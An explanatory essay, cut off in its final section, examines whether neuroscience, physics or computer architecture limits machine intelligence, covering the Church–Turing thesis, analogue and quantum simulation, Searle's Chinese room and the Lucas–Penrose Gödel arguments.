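# Whether computer architecture or physics limits machine intelligence

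## What do these arguments claim?

Since the 1950s, researchers in artificial intelligence have tried to make computers do what people do with their minds. Some critics reply that current computers cannot do all of this, however well people program them, because of the kind of machine they are. Their three main reasons come from neuroscience, physics and computer engineering.

One reason is that nobody understands the brain well enough to reproduce what it does. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made this case in MIT Technology Review in 2011, against the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that machines would overtake people by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that a machine as capable as a person needs the right software as well as fast hardware. Programmers could get that software from a detailed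 science of the brain, by duplicating a brain, or by inventing something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought each of these unlikely by 2045. They expected people at the end of the century to still be wondering whether machines would soon overtake them, in a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Allen & Greaves On Ems*.

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, bases his objection on physics. In a 2019 talk, *AI, Consciousness, Computation, and Physical Law*, he argued that conscious understanding is "essentially distinct from computation", but that the conscious brain obeys physical law. Both can be true only if some physical process in the brain has results that no computer could calculate. Penrose looks for that process in quantum mechanics, the theory of how matter behaves at the scale of atoms and below. Most scientists consider quantum mechanics irrelevant to how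 the brain works, according to Nautilus' *Roger Penrose on Why Consciousness Does Not Compute*.

The engineering objection is about how computers are laid out. Almost every computer follows the von Neumann design, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, in which one memory holds both program and data, and a separate processor fetches from it and acts in sequence. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks (1991) contrasted this with animals, whose nervous systems run huge numbers of slow operations at once. He blamed the von Neumann design for steering researchers towards the wrong models of thought, but did not say that a machine built that way could never be intelligent. Jung, Kalcher and colleagues (2023) go a little further in *Neuromorphic Computing* and suggest that the difference from the brain may keep standard computers from human-like intelligence.

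### Three kinds of limit

A *limit in principle* is something that no computer of the kind in question could do, whatever its speed and memory. Similarly, nobody can cover a floor with regular pentagons without leaving gaps, however many tiles they use, because each corner measures 108 degrees and no whole number of such corners adds up to 360. Computer scientists have proven that limits of this sort exist in computing. The best known is the halting problem: no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop.

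A *resource limit* means that a task is possible but would take too much time, energy or money. Someone who has forgotten the code of a four-dial bicycle lock can try all 10,000 settings in under six hours, at two seconds each. With twelve dials, the same method takes about 63,000 years. Chess was an early example in computing. Its rules leave nothing to chance, so a complete analysis is possible in principle, but Brooks recounts that there are so many legal positions that the first chess programmers had to rely on rules of thumb instead. Programs now beat every human player, though they still cannot analyse the whole game. A resource limit may therefore apply to only one way of doing a task, and another way may require less.

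A *limit of knowledge* is something a computer could do but nobody yet knows how to make it do. Similarly, someone who has never learned the piano can't play a Chopin nocturne on a working one, and a better piano wouldn't help.

How long a limit lasts depends on its kind. Overcoming a limit in principle requires a different kind of machine, while ordinary progress in hardware gradually reduces a limit of cost. A limit of knowledge might last a century or end with a single discovery, so its duration is the hardest to predict.

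Allen and Greaves describe a limit of knowledge, while Penrose describes a limit in principle that applies only to machines that do nothing except compute. A device that used the right physics might escape Penrose's limit. The objection to the von Neumann design is harder to classify, and doing so requires some knowledge of how computers work.

### How computers and brains work

An algorithm is a finite set of instructions that someone can follow mechanically, such as the steps of long division. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing gave this idea an exact form, the Turing machine. It consists of a tape divided into squares and a device that reads one square at a time. The device is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table of rules determines what the device writes on the square, which way it moves and which state it enters next. A task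 is computable if some Turing machine can complete it in a finite number of steps. Turing also described a universal machine, which reads a description of any other Turing machine, in effect a program, from its tape and does what that machine would do. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which nearly all computer scientists accept, Turing machines can carry out every algorithm.

A program is a list of instructions, and hardware is the equipment that carries them out. The same program can run on very different hardware. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle cites a demonstration by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that a computer can be built from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. With enough paper, it would reach the same answers as a supercomputer, but far more slowly.

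A computer's architecture, the arrangement of its processors and memory, sits between its hardware and its programs. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) describes how hardware restricts the possible architectures, and how each architecture restricts the algorithms that can run on it. A general-purpose machine can still imitate a different architecture step by step, so this dependence alone doesn't show that the wrong architecture rules out intelligence. Brooks notes that the standard mathematical model of a von Neumann machine is "polynomially equivalent" to a Turing machine, which means that each can imitate the other and that the number of steps grows by no more than a fixed power. The von Neumann design therefore doesn't change which tasks are computable, and unless the brain does something that is not computable, the engineering objection is about how much time and energy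 a computation takes.

The von Neumann bottleneck is the traffic between processor and memory needed to carry out each instruction. The processor keeps the address of the next instruction in a small counter. It sends that address to memory over a bus, the set of wires that joins the two, and memory sends back the instruction stored there. The processor then decodes the instruction, carries it out, and advances the counter to the next one. In a simple machine, adding two numbers takes one instruction to load the first number, another to add the second to it, and a third to store the result. The three instructions, the two numbers and the result must each cross the bus, so a single addition takes six crossings.

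A brain has no such division. Its signalling cells, the neurons, influence one another at junctions called synapses. When a neuron receives enough stimulation, it fires, sending a brief electrical pulse along a fibre to its synapses with other neurons. There the pulse usually releases a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with experience, so the parts that carry signals also store much of what the brain has learned.

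In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician Walter Pitts reduced all this to arithmetic. In the modern form of their model, which Bishop (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it*, sets out, a neuron fires when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b ≥ 0.

Each x is 1 if that input is active and 0 if not. Each w is the strength of a synapse, negative if the synapse inhibits firing, and b sets the threshold. With two inputs, both weights at 1 and b at −2, the neuron fires only if both inputs are active. With b at −1, either input is enough. These are the logical operations "and" and "or", and McCulloch and Pitts proved that networks of such units can implement any finite logical expression. Real neurons are much more complicated, but most artificial neural networks still descend from this model.

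*Toward General-Purpose AI* (2025) states that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 150 trillion synapses, or roughly 1,700 synapses per neuron. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which Jung and colleagues compare to the power of a light bulb.

### "The brain is not a computer"

Disputes about machine intelligence often come down to this slogan, which people can use to mean any of the three limits. Allen and Greaves use a version of it to argue for a limit of knowledge. In a passage that Kling reproduces in *The Complexity Brake*, they say that the brain is unlike a computer with its billions of identical transistors, because evolution has shaped every brain structure for a particular job. They conclude that understanding the brain will be slow work. The evidence for such a claim is the state of the science, which supports them. Scientific American's *The Singularity and the Neural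 Code* quotes the Nobel laureate Eric Kandel saying that "no one has the foggiest notion" how brains make minds. *Creating Intelligence* (2026) argues more narrowly that scientists can describe a neurotransmitter in great detail yet know very little about what the brain computes. Still, evidence about neuroscience counts against strong AI only if engineers need neuroscience to build it.

Jung and colleagues also start from the difference in construction between standard computers and brains, and suggest that it may limit the intelligence of computers. They then compare energy use, reporting that the brain does vastly more arithmetic per joule. Such figures are the right evidence for a limit of cost, along with estimates of how many operations a task needs and what hardware is likely to cost in future. They are not evidence that a less efficient machine could not do the task at all.

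An argument that machine intelligence is limited in principle needs both a proof and evidence about people. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, argues that computability is a mathematical notion, so only a logical or mathematical argument could show that some part of cognition is not computable. He adds that no such argument has won the general acceptance that the halting problem has. That seems right, but a proof would show only that no program performs a certain task. We would still have to observe people to find out whether they perform it.

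The slogan can also be true without implying any limit. In *Brains as Computers*, Brette (2022) argues that a computer is by definition programmable and that brains are not, at least not literally. Brette compares brains to the solar system, where planets follow laws but do not run an algorithm. Astronomers use algorithms to predict the planets' positions, and Brette accepts that computers can simulate models of neurons in the same way. The psychologist Robert Epstein wrote "We are organisms, not computers" in a 2016 essay quoted in Nautilus' *Yes, Your Brain Does Process Information*. He was attacking a metaphor, arguing that fifty years of treating the brain as an information processor had taught psychologists very little.

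The opposite slogan, that the brain is a computer, is no more informative. The New York Times' *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer* defends it because neural systems transmit signals, integrate information and turn inputs into outputs. Many computer scientists would agree, since they call any machinery a computer if it could in theory carry out every algorithm, as a person with a pencil and unlimited paper could. Even Searle, the best-known opponent of the idea that running a program could be enough to produce a mind, agreed ("Of course the brain is a digital computer"), because on a loose enough definition everything is one.

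### Two senses of strong AI

Strong AI now means a machine that matches people across the full range of intellectual tasks. This definition mentions only performance. So do most definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a newer name for much the same goal, as *Creating Intelligence* observes. The emphasis on performance is older than either term. Rapaport quotes the 1955 proposal that named artificial intelligence, which describes the problem as getting a machine to act in ways that people would call intelligent in a human.

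Searle coined the term "strong AI" for a different idea, that a computer with the right program "really is a mind" and literally understands things. Weak AI is the view that a computer is only a useful tool for studying minds, and Searle did not object to it.

Searle's argument against the stronger thesis starts from the premise that processes in the brain cause understanding. Searle then argues that running a program is never enough to produce it. To show this, Searle imagines a person who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with English rules for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. By following the rules, the person answers questions in Chinese perfectly without understanding any Chinese. Searle concludes that the brain does not produce understanding merely by running a program, and that any machine that understands must have causal powers equal to the brain's. Such a machine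 need not be biological, and Searle leaves open which materials would work. Simulating the brain on a computer would not be enough, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. Some critics reply that the room as a whole understands Chinese, even if the person doesn't. Searle answers that the person could memorise the rules, do all the work outdoors, and still not understand a word.

Searle's Chinese room argument sets no limit on performance. Searle stipulates that the room's answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, and says that a system could match a speaker's inputs and outputs without understanding. If Searle is correct, a machine could do every intellectual task that people do without having a mind. It would count as strong AI in the current sense, but not in Searle's, which requires a mind.

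Writers often shift from one sense to the other without saying so. Bishop quotes Searle's definition and then moves, within a sentence, to machines that exceed people at all tasks. Later Bishop treats "genuine" understanding and the ability to carry knowledge from one field to another as a single missing ingredient. The second is a matter of performance, and a machine can show that it has the ability by using it. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, argues that AGI cannot emerge from current neural networks at any scale because their architecture is insufficient for genuine understanding, and draws on Searle's room among other sources. Even if the room shows that such networks understand nothing, it does not establish a limit on what they can do.

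A claim about consciousness would imply a limit on machine performance if conscious understanding produced results that no program could imitate. Penrose's argument depends on that premise, but Searle's does not. Penrose's 2019 talk uses examples from chess and mathematics, where understanding should affect the answers people reach.

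## Can an ordinary computer compute everything a brain does?

If a computer can compute everything a brain does, the design of computers sets no limit in principle on how well they can think. Penrose's argument therefore requires the brain to do something no program could imitate. People often answer him by citing the Church–Turing thesis, but that thesis only covers what can be calculated by following step-by-step rules. The claim that would answer him, that a computer can simulate any physical process, is less certain.

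### The thesis about clerks and the thesis about physics

In 1936 a "computer" was a clerk employed to carry out long calculations by fixed rules, and Turing designed his machine as a model of such a clerk. The clerk follows an algorithm, which logicians also call an effective method. *The Church-Turing Thesis* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997) notes that such a method demands no insight or ingenuity. A person could carry it out with only pencil and paper. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can calculate anything that a clerk could calculate by an effective method. The logician Alonzo Church independently reached an equivalent thesis, also in 1936.

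Turing argued for the thesis by listing the limits of a clerk doing a calculation. The clerk can tell apart only so many symbols, see only so much of the page at once, and have only a finite number of states of mind that matter to the calculation. If this list is right, a Turing machine can provably do the clerk's work. But nobody has proved that the list is right, so the thesis isn't a theorem. Some logicians think a proof is possible, but Turing did not, and wrote of a closely related thesis that "Propaganda is more appropriate to it than proof". There is still good evidence for the thesis. In 1936 logicians put forward several very different definitions of what is calculable, which turned out to cover the same functions, and nobody has found a counterexample since.

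Turing's list describes how a clerk works, but nothing on it describes neurons, which do not read instructions. Searle overlooked this in 1992 when he argued that Church's thesis makes it trivially true that a digital computer can simulate the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Church's and Turing's arguments do not support claims about simulating physical systems.

The version of the Church-Turing thesis relevant to machine intelligence is about physical systems. The physicists Stephen Wolfram and David Deutsch each proposed such a version in 1985, and Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, combine the two into the claim that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. The claim mentions accuracy because many physical quantities seem to vary continuously. There are more real numbers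 than programs, so no program can generate the digits of most real numbers, and a digital computer has to round.

This version can't be a mathematical theorem either, because it depends on the laws of physics. The main evidence for it is that physicists have simulated many systems. *Physically-Relativized Church-Turing Hypotheses* (2008) compares it to the ban on perpetual motion, which became a law after people repeatedly failed to build such machines. Copeland and Shagrir consider a still stronger version, that a Turing machine can calculate every physical aspect of every system's behaviour. They know of "not a shred of evidence" that it is false in the actual universe, but think it premature to call it true.

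Strong AI requires only that computers can simulate brains well enough to match what people can do, not that they can simulate everything in the universe. *Computing over the Reals* gives the toss of a coin as an example of something virtually impossible to simulate numerically, because tiny differences in the throw change the result. Brains may be just as sensitive, in which case a simulation might fail to predict what a particular person will say. It could still produce something the person might well have said, just as a simulated coin comes up heads half the time. True randomness in the brain would not make much difference. No program can generate an endless random sequence by itself, but engineers can connect a computer to a physical source of random numbers.

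### How one processor does the work of many

Neurons all work at the same time, while a single processor does one thing after another. To see why this doesn't change which results the processor can reach, take a network of 1,000 simple units that update together in rounds. In the networks that Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, studied, each unit's new state depends only on the old states of the units and on any signals from outside. Leaving out the outside signals, the rule for unit i is

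new xᵢ = σ(wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢₙxₙ + bᵢ),

where the x's on the right are all old states, and the w's and bᵢ play the same part as in McCulloch and Pitts's model. The function σ keeps the result between 0 and 1: it turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1, and leaves the rest alone.

A single processor can reproduce one round as follows:

1. Store the current states of all 1,000 units in a list.
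2. Work out the new state of unit 1 from that list, and write it in a second list.
3. Do the same for units 2 to 1,000, always reading from the first list.
4. When the second list is complete, switch the two lists and begin the next round.

The second list is essential. Suppose two units copy each other, and the first is at 1 and the second at 0. In a parallel network, they swap values every round. If a processor overwrote the first unit's state before updating the second, the second unit would copy the new 0 instead of the old 1, and both would stay at 0 forever.

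With two lists, the processor computes exactly the same numbers as the parallel network, but it takes about 1,000 times as many steps. If updating one unit takes a microsecond, a machine with a processor for every unit finishes 5,000 rounds in 5 milliseconds. The single processor has to make 5 million updates, which takes 5 seconds, so it would have to be 1,000 times as fast to keep up.

Real neurons have no common clock, so they don't update in rounds. Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, deal with this by dividing time into windows and recording when each neuron fires within each window. For biological neurons, a window could be about 30 milliseconds long. If there is no noise, the firings in one window completely determine those in the next, so a window can serve as a round. Programmers who simulate neurons usually use much shorter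 time steps, and shorten them further when they need more accuracy.

In 1980, Robin Gandy argued that, under certain assumptions, a Turing machine can calculate the behaviour of any deterministic machine that moves between discrete states, including parallel machines. Two of his assumptions were that a machine's parts cannot be smaller than some minimum size and that signals between them cannot travel faster than some maximum speed. Critics have since found kinds of machine that don't fit all the assumptions, including some whose parts work without a common clock, so Gandy's argument doesn't prove the physical thesis. It also leaves out machines whose states vary continuously, and a neuron seems to be partly of that kind, because its membrane voltage can take any value within a range.

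### Analogue networks

An analogue machine computes with continuously varying quantities. In theory, such machines can be more powerful than Turing machines, as Siegelmann and Sontag proved for networks that follow the rule above. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) explains that what these networks can compute depends on what kind of numbers their weights are. If all the weights are whole numbers, a network is only as powerful as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape to write on, such as a turnstile that is either locked or unlocked. If the weights are fractions, a network can imitate any Turing machine. If the weights can be any real numbers, including those with infinitely many digits, some networks can compute things that no Turing machine can.

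The extra power comes from what the digits contain. If a weight's nth digit were 1 when the nth computer program eventually stops and 0 when it runs for ever, a network that could read the weight digit by digit would solve the halting problem. To read a digit, the network multiplies the weight by 10, which moves the first digit in front of the point, then subtracts that digit and repeats the process with the rest. Siegelmann and Sontag use a more elaborate weight, which contains the designs of an infinite series of circuits, one for each length of input. The designs are written in base 9 with even digits only, which leaves gaps between the possible values so that the units can tell one digit from another. A fixed network of roughly 1,000 units finds the design for its input's length and works out what that circuit would do.

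According to Siegelmann and Sontag, one irrational weight is enough for a neural network to compute more than an ordinary computer can, but the weight must be non-computable, meaning that no program can generate its digits. π wouldn't work, because a program can generate its digits and could therefore imitate the network. It's hard to see how a brain would acquire a non-computable weight. A weight chosen at random would almost certainly be non-computable, but its digits wouldn't encode the answers to any problem.

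Precision is also a problem. Siegelmann and Sontag proved that the number of binary digits that matter grows in proportion to how long the network runs, so over any fixed period an ordinary computer with suitably rounded weights would give the same answers. The proof also implies that a network must hold its values extremely precisely to benefit from the later digits. If each step used up one binary digit, a network that made 1,000 steps a second would need 3.6 million digits after an hour. Real analogue devices are far less precise than this. *Beyond Silicon* (Fischer, Ay and colleagues, 2026), a survey of computing with physical materials, reports that noise often limits practical analogue systems to less precision than an ordinary 32-bit number.

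Maass and Orponen studied analogue networks in which a small random disturbance is added to the state at every step. They required only that the network give the right answer with some fixed probability above one half. They found that any such noise, however small, reduces these networks to finite automata, no matter how long they run or what real numbers they have as weights. The same is true of networks of neurons that communicate in pulses. Roughly speaking, noise blurs neighbouring states together, so if a network's values stay within fixed bounds, only a finite number of its states can be reliably distinguished. A pointer on a scale from 0 to 1 has infinitely many positions, but if it trembles by a hundredth either way, only about fifty can be reliably distinguished.

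Some kinds of noise cause an even greater loss. *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, by Maass and Sontag, considers noise that follows a bell curve, so a large disturbance is always possible, though unlikely. With this noise, a network with feedback cannot reliably tell whether an arbitrarily long string of digits began with a 0, because it eventually loses that information. Sontag was also an author of the earlier result that analogue networks surpass Turing machines.

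A noisy brain can still be powerful. A laptop is also a finite automaton, strictly speaking, because its memory is finite, and the number of states can be enormous. But noise removes the reason for thinking that analogue brains could do what no digital computer can. Siegelmann and Sontag presented their networks as a possible answer to Penrose's challenge, but added that the work might be irrelevant to human thought because neurons are often considered imprecise. They suggested, however, that the imprecision might lie only in what observers can measure. Siegelmann (2003), in *Neural and Super-Turing Computing*, continued to defend a model of neural computing that goes beyond Turing machines. Noise within the neurons themselves would defeat this defence, because Maass and Orponen's proof concerns disturbances to the network's own states, not how well anyone can measure them.

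### Quantum computers

A bit in an ordinary computer is either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can also be in a combination of both called a superposition. Two qubits have four possible combinations of values (00, 01, 10 and 11), and their joint state assigns a number called an amplitude to each. The squared size of an amplitude is the probability that measuring the qubits gives that combination. Three qubits need eight amplitudes, and N qubits need 2 to the power N.

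An ordinary computer can keep all these amplitudes in a list. To simulate an operation on one qubit, it takes the amplitudes in pairs and multiplies each pair by a small table of numbers. At the end it calculates the probability of each outcome and uses a random number to choose one. All of this is arithmetic, so a Turing machine can compute anything a quantum computer can.

However, the list of amplitudes doubles in length with every added qubit. Each amplitude is a complex number, which takes up 16 bytes at the usual precision, 8 for each of its two parts. The list for 30 qubits therefore needs 17 gigabytes, which fits into the memory of a good laptop. The list for 50 qubits has 2 to the power 50 amplitudes, or about 1.126 quadrillion, and needs about 18 petabytes. The list for 300 qubits would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

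De Raedt, Kraus and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer*, were the first to simulate a general-purpose quantum computer of 50 qubits. Storing the full list of amplitudes at 16 bytes each would take 18 petabytes, more than the usable memory of JUPITER, the supercomputer they used. They stored each amplitude in 2 bytes instead, which generally loses some precision, and spread the resulting 2.25 petabytes over 16,384 processing units. *Large-Scale Quantum Circuit Simulation on an Exascale System for QPU Benchmarking* (2026) compares several simulators that store the full list, and only the one De Raedt and colleagues used has gone beyond 42 qubits.

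The time needed grows in the same way, because a single operation generally changes every amplitude in the list. Some methods need less memory but generally take even longer. Shortcuts exist for special cases, particularly when the qubits have little entanglement, the quantum connection that makes it impossible to describe each one separately. De Raedt and colleagues mention a program that uses the structure of particular circuits to calculate a small fraction of the amplitudes for up to 100 qubits. Every known general method for simulating a quantum computer takes exponential time, though nobody has proved that this is unavoidable. The usual example of what this may mean in practice is factoring large numbers, which a quantum computer could do far faster with Peter Shor's algorithm than an ordinary computer could with the best known methods.

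If thinking depended on a few hundred strongly entangled qubits in the brain, ordinary computers might never have enough time or memory to simulate it directly. They might still be able to do the same tasks in another way, and a large enough quantum computer could run the simulation.

The same is true of the other differences. Simulating the brain's parallel activity multiplies the number of steps, and simulating its continuous signals requires more digits and shorter time steps. Together, these affect how much computing power a simulation of a whole brain would need. Only a physical process whose results no Turing machine could calculate, even approximately, would set a limit in principle.

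### Is a simulated brain enough?

Searle's comparison with a rainstorm depends on the difference between simulating a process and having it. Copeland and Shagrir similarly distinguish simulating a process from duplicating it. In John Conway's Game of Life, all the cells of a grid change at once. A Turing machine changes one square at a time, so it can't duplicate that process, though it can work out every pattern that appears on the grid.

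Whether a simulation can replace the original process depends on what one wants from it. A program that simulates a pocket calculator gives sums just as correct as the calculator's, and the same is true of a simulated chess player's moves or a simulated mathematician's proofs. Strong AI requires only results of this kind. A simulation's main drawback is that it may be slower, and a good answer may be useless if it takes a thousand times as long.

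### Physics that no computer could simulate

Critics of the physical thesis doubt that a computer could simulate everything a brain does. They can point out that the thesis extrapolates from processes that physicists have managed to simulate, which are not a fair sample of all processes. They can also cite theories that allow non-computable behaviour. In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that a wave obeying the standard three-dimensional wave equation can start from a computable state and develop in a way that no Turing machine can calculate. No one yet knows whether the starting states they used can occur in nature.

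The mathematician István Németi and colleagues describe another example, which uses general relativity. A traveller leaves a computer running on Earth and flies towards a rotating black hole. Gravity slows the traveller's clock relative to the computer's, without limit, so that the computer's endless future fits into a finite amount of the traveller's time. The computer runs a program and sends a signal if the program stops. If no signal has come by a certain moment, the traveller knows that the program never stops, which solves the halting problem. The scheme seems to be consistent with known physics, but it needs a computer that keeps working for ever.

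In a result closer to ordinary matter, the physicist Toby Cubitt and colleagues proved in 2015 that no algorithm can tell, for every material of a certain idealised kind, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. This threatens the strongest version of the physical thesis, but not necessarily the version about simulation. Copeland and Shagrir compare the case to that of a Turing machine, whose every step is easy to follow even though no program can tell in general whether it will ever stop. To simulate a brain, a computer has to work out what happens next, but it doesn't have to answer every question about what would happen in an unlimited future.

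These examples are good reasons not to treat the physical thesis as established. They give much less support to a limit on machine intelligence, because none of them describes anything that happens in a brain. Ord points out in *Hypercomputation* that even if the universe is non-computable, it might be impossible to harness its extra power in any machine. The same could be true of brains. To show that computers can't match people, someone would have to find a non-computable process that occurs in living tissue, withstands the noise there and affects what people say and do. Penrose proposes such a process, a non-computable kind of quantum collapse, and the main argument that people need one comes from mathematics.

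## Does Gödel's theorem show that mathematicians do what no computer can?

Penrose's argument starts from a theorem about formal systems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system has axioms, which are the statements it starts from, and rules for deriving further statements. The rules are exact enough for a program to check any proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. According to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no consistent formal system that can do basic arithmetic can prove every true statement about whole numbers.

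A computer that produces theorems by following a program is in effect a formal system. If people can always see the truth of the statement that such a computer can't prove, they can do something it can't. Nearly all logicians reject this argument, though they disagree about where it goes wrong.

### A sentence about its own proof

Gödel began by turning formulas into numbers. Each symbol gets a code, for example 1 for "0" and 2 for "=". The formula 0 = 0 then has the codes 1, 2 and 1, which Gödel's method combines into 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Every whole number breaks down into primes in only one way, so anyone can recover the formula from its number. A proof is a list of formulas, so it has a number too. Whether one number stands for a proof of the formula that another number stands for is then a question of arithmetic, and the system can express it.

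Let D(x) be the formula "Putting x in place of the variable in formula number x gives a sentence that has no proof in this system." D(x) has a number of its own, say d. Putting d in place of x gives the sentence D(d), which states that putting d in place of the variable in formula number d gives a sentence with no proof. Formula number d is D(x), so the sentence with no proof is D(d) itself. Logicians usually call this sentence G, so G states that G has no proof.

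Suppose the system could prove G. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system could also prove that G has a proof, which contradicts G. The system would then be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore can't prove G. That is what G states, so G is true.

The system can carry out this reasoning too, and so prove "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove G, which no consistent system of this kind can do. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Much of the dispute about minds is over whether mathematicians can know that such a system is consistent.

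### Lucas's argument

The philosopher John Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the theorem to argue that minds are not machines. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A machine has a finite number of parts, so it has a fixed set of basic operations and starting assumptions. These amount to the rules and axioms of a formal system, and what the machine can produce as true are the system's theorems.
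2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a sentence G that it cannot produce as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine can't, so the machine is not a complete model of the person's mind.
5. The same reasoning works against any other machine, so no machine is a complete model of a mind.

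An engineer could add G to the machine's axioms, but the result is a new machine with a new unprovable sentence. Even a machine with a routine for adding such sentences one after another has a further sentence it can't prove. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which the believer in machines first specifies one machine, and the critic then has to find something it can't do.

Lucas concluded only that no single machine could imitate every piece of intelligent behaviour. He thought engineers could build a machine to imitate any particular piece, much as there is a number greater than any given number but no number greater than all of them. He called the question that the machine cannot answer "rather niggling". He also allowed that a very complicated system of valves and relays might begin to have a mind of its own, but said that it would then "cease to be a machine, within the meaning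 of the act". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* states that strong AI is impossible if Lucas is right. That follows only if strong AI requires a machine to match people on every sentence of arithmetic that they could ever come to accept, however long and obscure.

### Penrose's version

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose tried to rule out the possibility that mathematicians follow a program too complicated for them to assess. He argued that mathematicians break a proof down until each step is obvious, rather than accepting results on the authority of rules they can't understand. Critics replied that the steps may be obvious even if the brain processes that find and recognise them are not. A chess player can show that a move forces checkmate without knowing how their brain found it.

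*Shadows of the Mind* (1994) puts the argument in terms of Turing machines. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (2003), a look back at his own paper, Lucas agrees that Turing's theorem is easier to prove and applies more directly to machines. All programs that take one number as input can be put in a numbered list. Suppose that a program A contains every method mathematicians have for establishing that a program never stops. Given two numbers, q and n, A stops only if it has established that program q never stops on input n. Suppose also that A is sound, meaning it is never wrong.

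1. Give A the same number twice. Used in this way, A needs only one input, so it is one of the programs on the list. Call its number k.
2. Now let the input be k. A's work on the pair k and k is the same computation as program k running on input k.
3. If this computation stopped, A would have established that program k never stops on input k. But it has just stopped, so A would be wrong.
4. A is never wrong, so the computation never stops.
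5. Mathematicians have now established that program k never stops on input k, which A can't do. A therefore does not contain all their methods.

The last step works only if mathematicians know that A is sound. Penrose therefore concluded that they use no procedure that they could know to be sound. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) agreed but saw no threat to AI in this. A computer could have all of a mathematician's abilities and be sound, although no one with only those abilities could establish that it was sound.

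Penrose's answer was that mathematicians could check the axioms and rules of such a system one at a time. But a program that simulates a brain need not have anything like axioms. It takes in a statement, runs for a while, and outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians can construct an equivalent system of axioms and rules, but as Chalmers points out, each rule might be about as complicated as the original program. A mathematician would then learn no more from inspecting the rules than from inspecting a list of every synapse in a brain.

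### Could people know that they are consistent machines?

Lucas's step 3 leaves out a condition. As the philosopher Hilary Putnam objected, a person can prove about an arbitrary machine only that G is true if the machine is consistent, and the machine can prove this too. Consistency can be hard to judge, even for experts. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the axioms from which Gottlob Frege had spent years trying to derive arithmetic.

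Mathematicians do accept the Gödel sentences of some systems as true, such as that of Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers. But a computer can prove that sentence if it starts from the axioms of set theory, a stronger system. The fact that people recognize such sentences as true is therefore not evidence that they have an ability computers lack.

Lucas conceded that there is "no absolute proof" of a machine's consistency. He argued that people may assume their own consistency, since otherwise they could not think at all, and that a machine is consistent if it accurately models a consistent person. To use this argument, Lucas would have to know that the machine accurately models him.

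In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out that a person might be a machine without being able to discover which one. Introspection doesn't reveal it. A brain scan might, but Chalmers notes that the scan would bring in information from outside. Under the theorem, a system can't establish its own consistency from its own resources, but a person with a brain scan has additional resources. The scan would also be hard to use. At one synapse a second, reading out the strengths of 150 trillion synapses would take almost 5 million years. In Lucas's game, the believer in machines must produce one for inspection, but people could be machines even if nobody could ever write down the program.

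Putnam also suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines, to which the theorem does not apply. Lucas replied that a formal system with a single contradiction can prove anything, whereas people who notice a contradiction give something up. He argued that their contradictions are mistakes, like the occasional malfunctions of a machine. That describes people fairly, but engineers can also build machines that hold beliefs provisionally and drop them when they conflict. Lucas objected that if such a machine follows definite rules, it has a Gödel sentence too. It does, but only if the beliefs it finally settles on are consistent, which nobody can guarantee for a machine or a person.

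Even experts make mistakes, as Penrose did in his own book. Penrose (1996) admitted that its first two printings misstated a technical point about Gödel's theorem, which the logician Solomon Feferman and two others had noticed. He said the mistake did not affect his main argument, and that the argument concerns an idealised mathematician, not a real one who makes mistakes.

Real mathematicians prove only a finite number of theorems before they die, and a program can print any finite list, so no record of what people have proved could show that they surpass every computer. The argument therefore depends on idealised mathematicians, who have unlimited time and never make a lasting mistake, and our only evidence about them is what we suppose they would do. Chalmers was willing to grant the idealisation because he thought the argument failed even with it.

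### The argument from "I am F"

*Shadows of the Mind* contains another argument, which Chalmers considered much better. It does not require mathematicians to recognise their own program or to check its rules. In the form that Penrose gave it in 1996, a mathematician looks at a formal system F and reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that F captures every method of proof available to me, or "I am F" for short.
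2. My methods are sound, so on this supposition F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". On the same supposition, the extra axiom is true, so F′ is sound as well.
4. The Gödel sentence of F′ is then true, and F′ can't prove it.
5. But I have just worked out that if I am F, this sentence is true. F′ is supposed to contain all my methods and the statement that I am F, so it should be able to prove the sentence.
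6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

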